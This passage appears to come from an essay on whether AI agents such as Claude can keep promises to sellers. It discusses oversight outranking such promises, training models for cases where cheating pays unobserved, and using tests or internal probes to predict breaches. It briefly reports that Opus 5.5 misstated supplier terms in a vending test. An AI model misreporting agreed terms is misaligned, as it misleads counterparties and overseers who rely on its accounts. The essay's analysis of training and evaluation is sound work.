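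The constitution also ranks not undermining appropriate human oversight above Claude's other values. If Anthropic decides to stop or retrain a model that has promised to pay a seller tomorrow, the model is not supposed to resist for the seller's sake. This is reasonable while nobody can verify a model's values. But the seller should then treat Claude's promise as holding only while Anthropic lets the model carry it out, and should also want a promise from whoever is using the model.

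A written aim is only evidence of what the developer wanted. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released after publishing the constitution, still misstated the terms it had agreed with suppliers in the vending test. To train a model to keep promises, a developer would have to reward it for what it does as well as what it says, in cases where nobody seems to be checking and cheating is profitable. The training would also need cases where the promisee releases the model from its promise, and cases where the model should not have promised, such as an agreement to fix prices. Otherwise the model might learn to do everything it had said it would do.

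Developers would then have to show sellers that the training had worked. They can run repeated test sales and look for patterns inside the model that predict a breach. Both methods help sellers better estimate how likely the model is to pay in sales like the ones tested, but they give little assurance about a model that has since become much more capable.

Hawley argued in *How to Be Trustworthy* (2019) that being trustworthy partly means avoiding commitments one may be unable to meet. This part of trustworthiness may be easier to train, because it requires a model to judge its own abilities but not to resist temptation. A model with this skill would sometimes tell the seller that it wasn't sure it would have the 60 tomorrow, and he would keep his goods.
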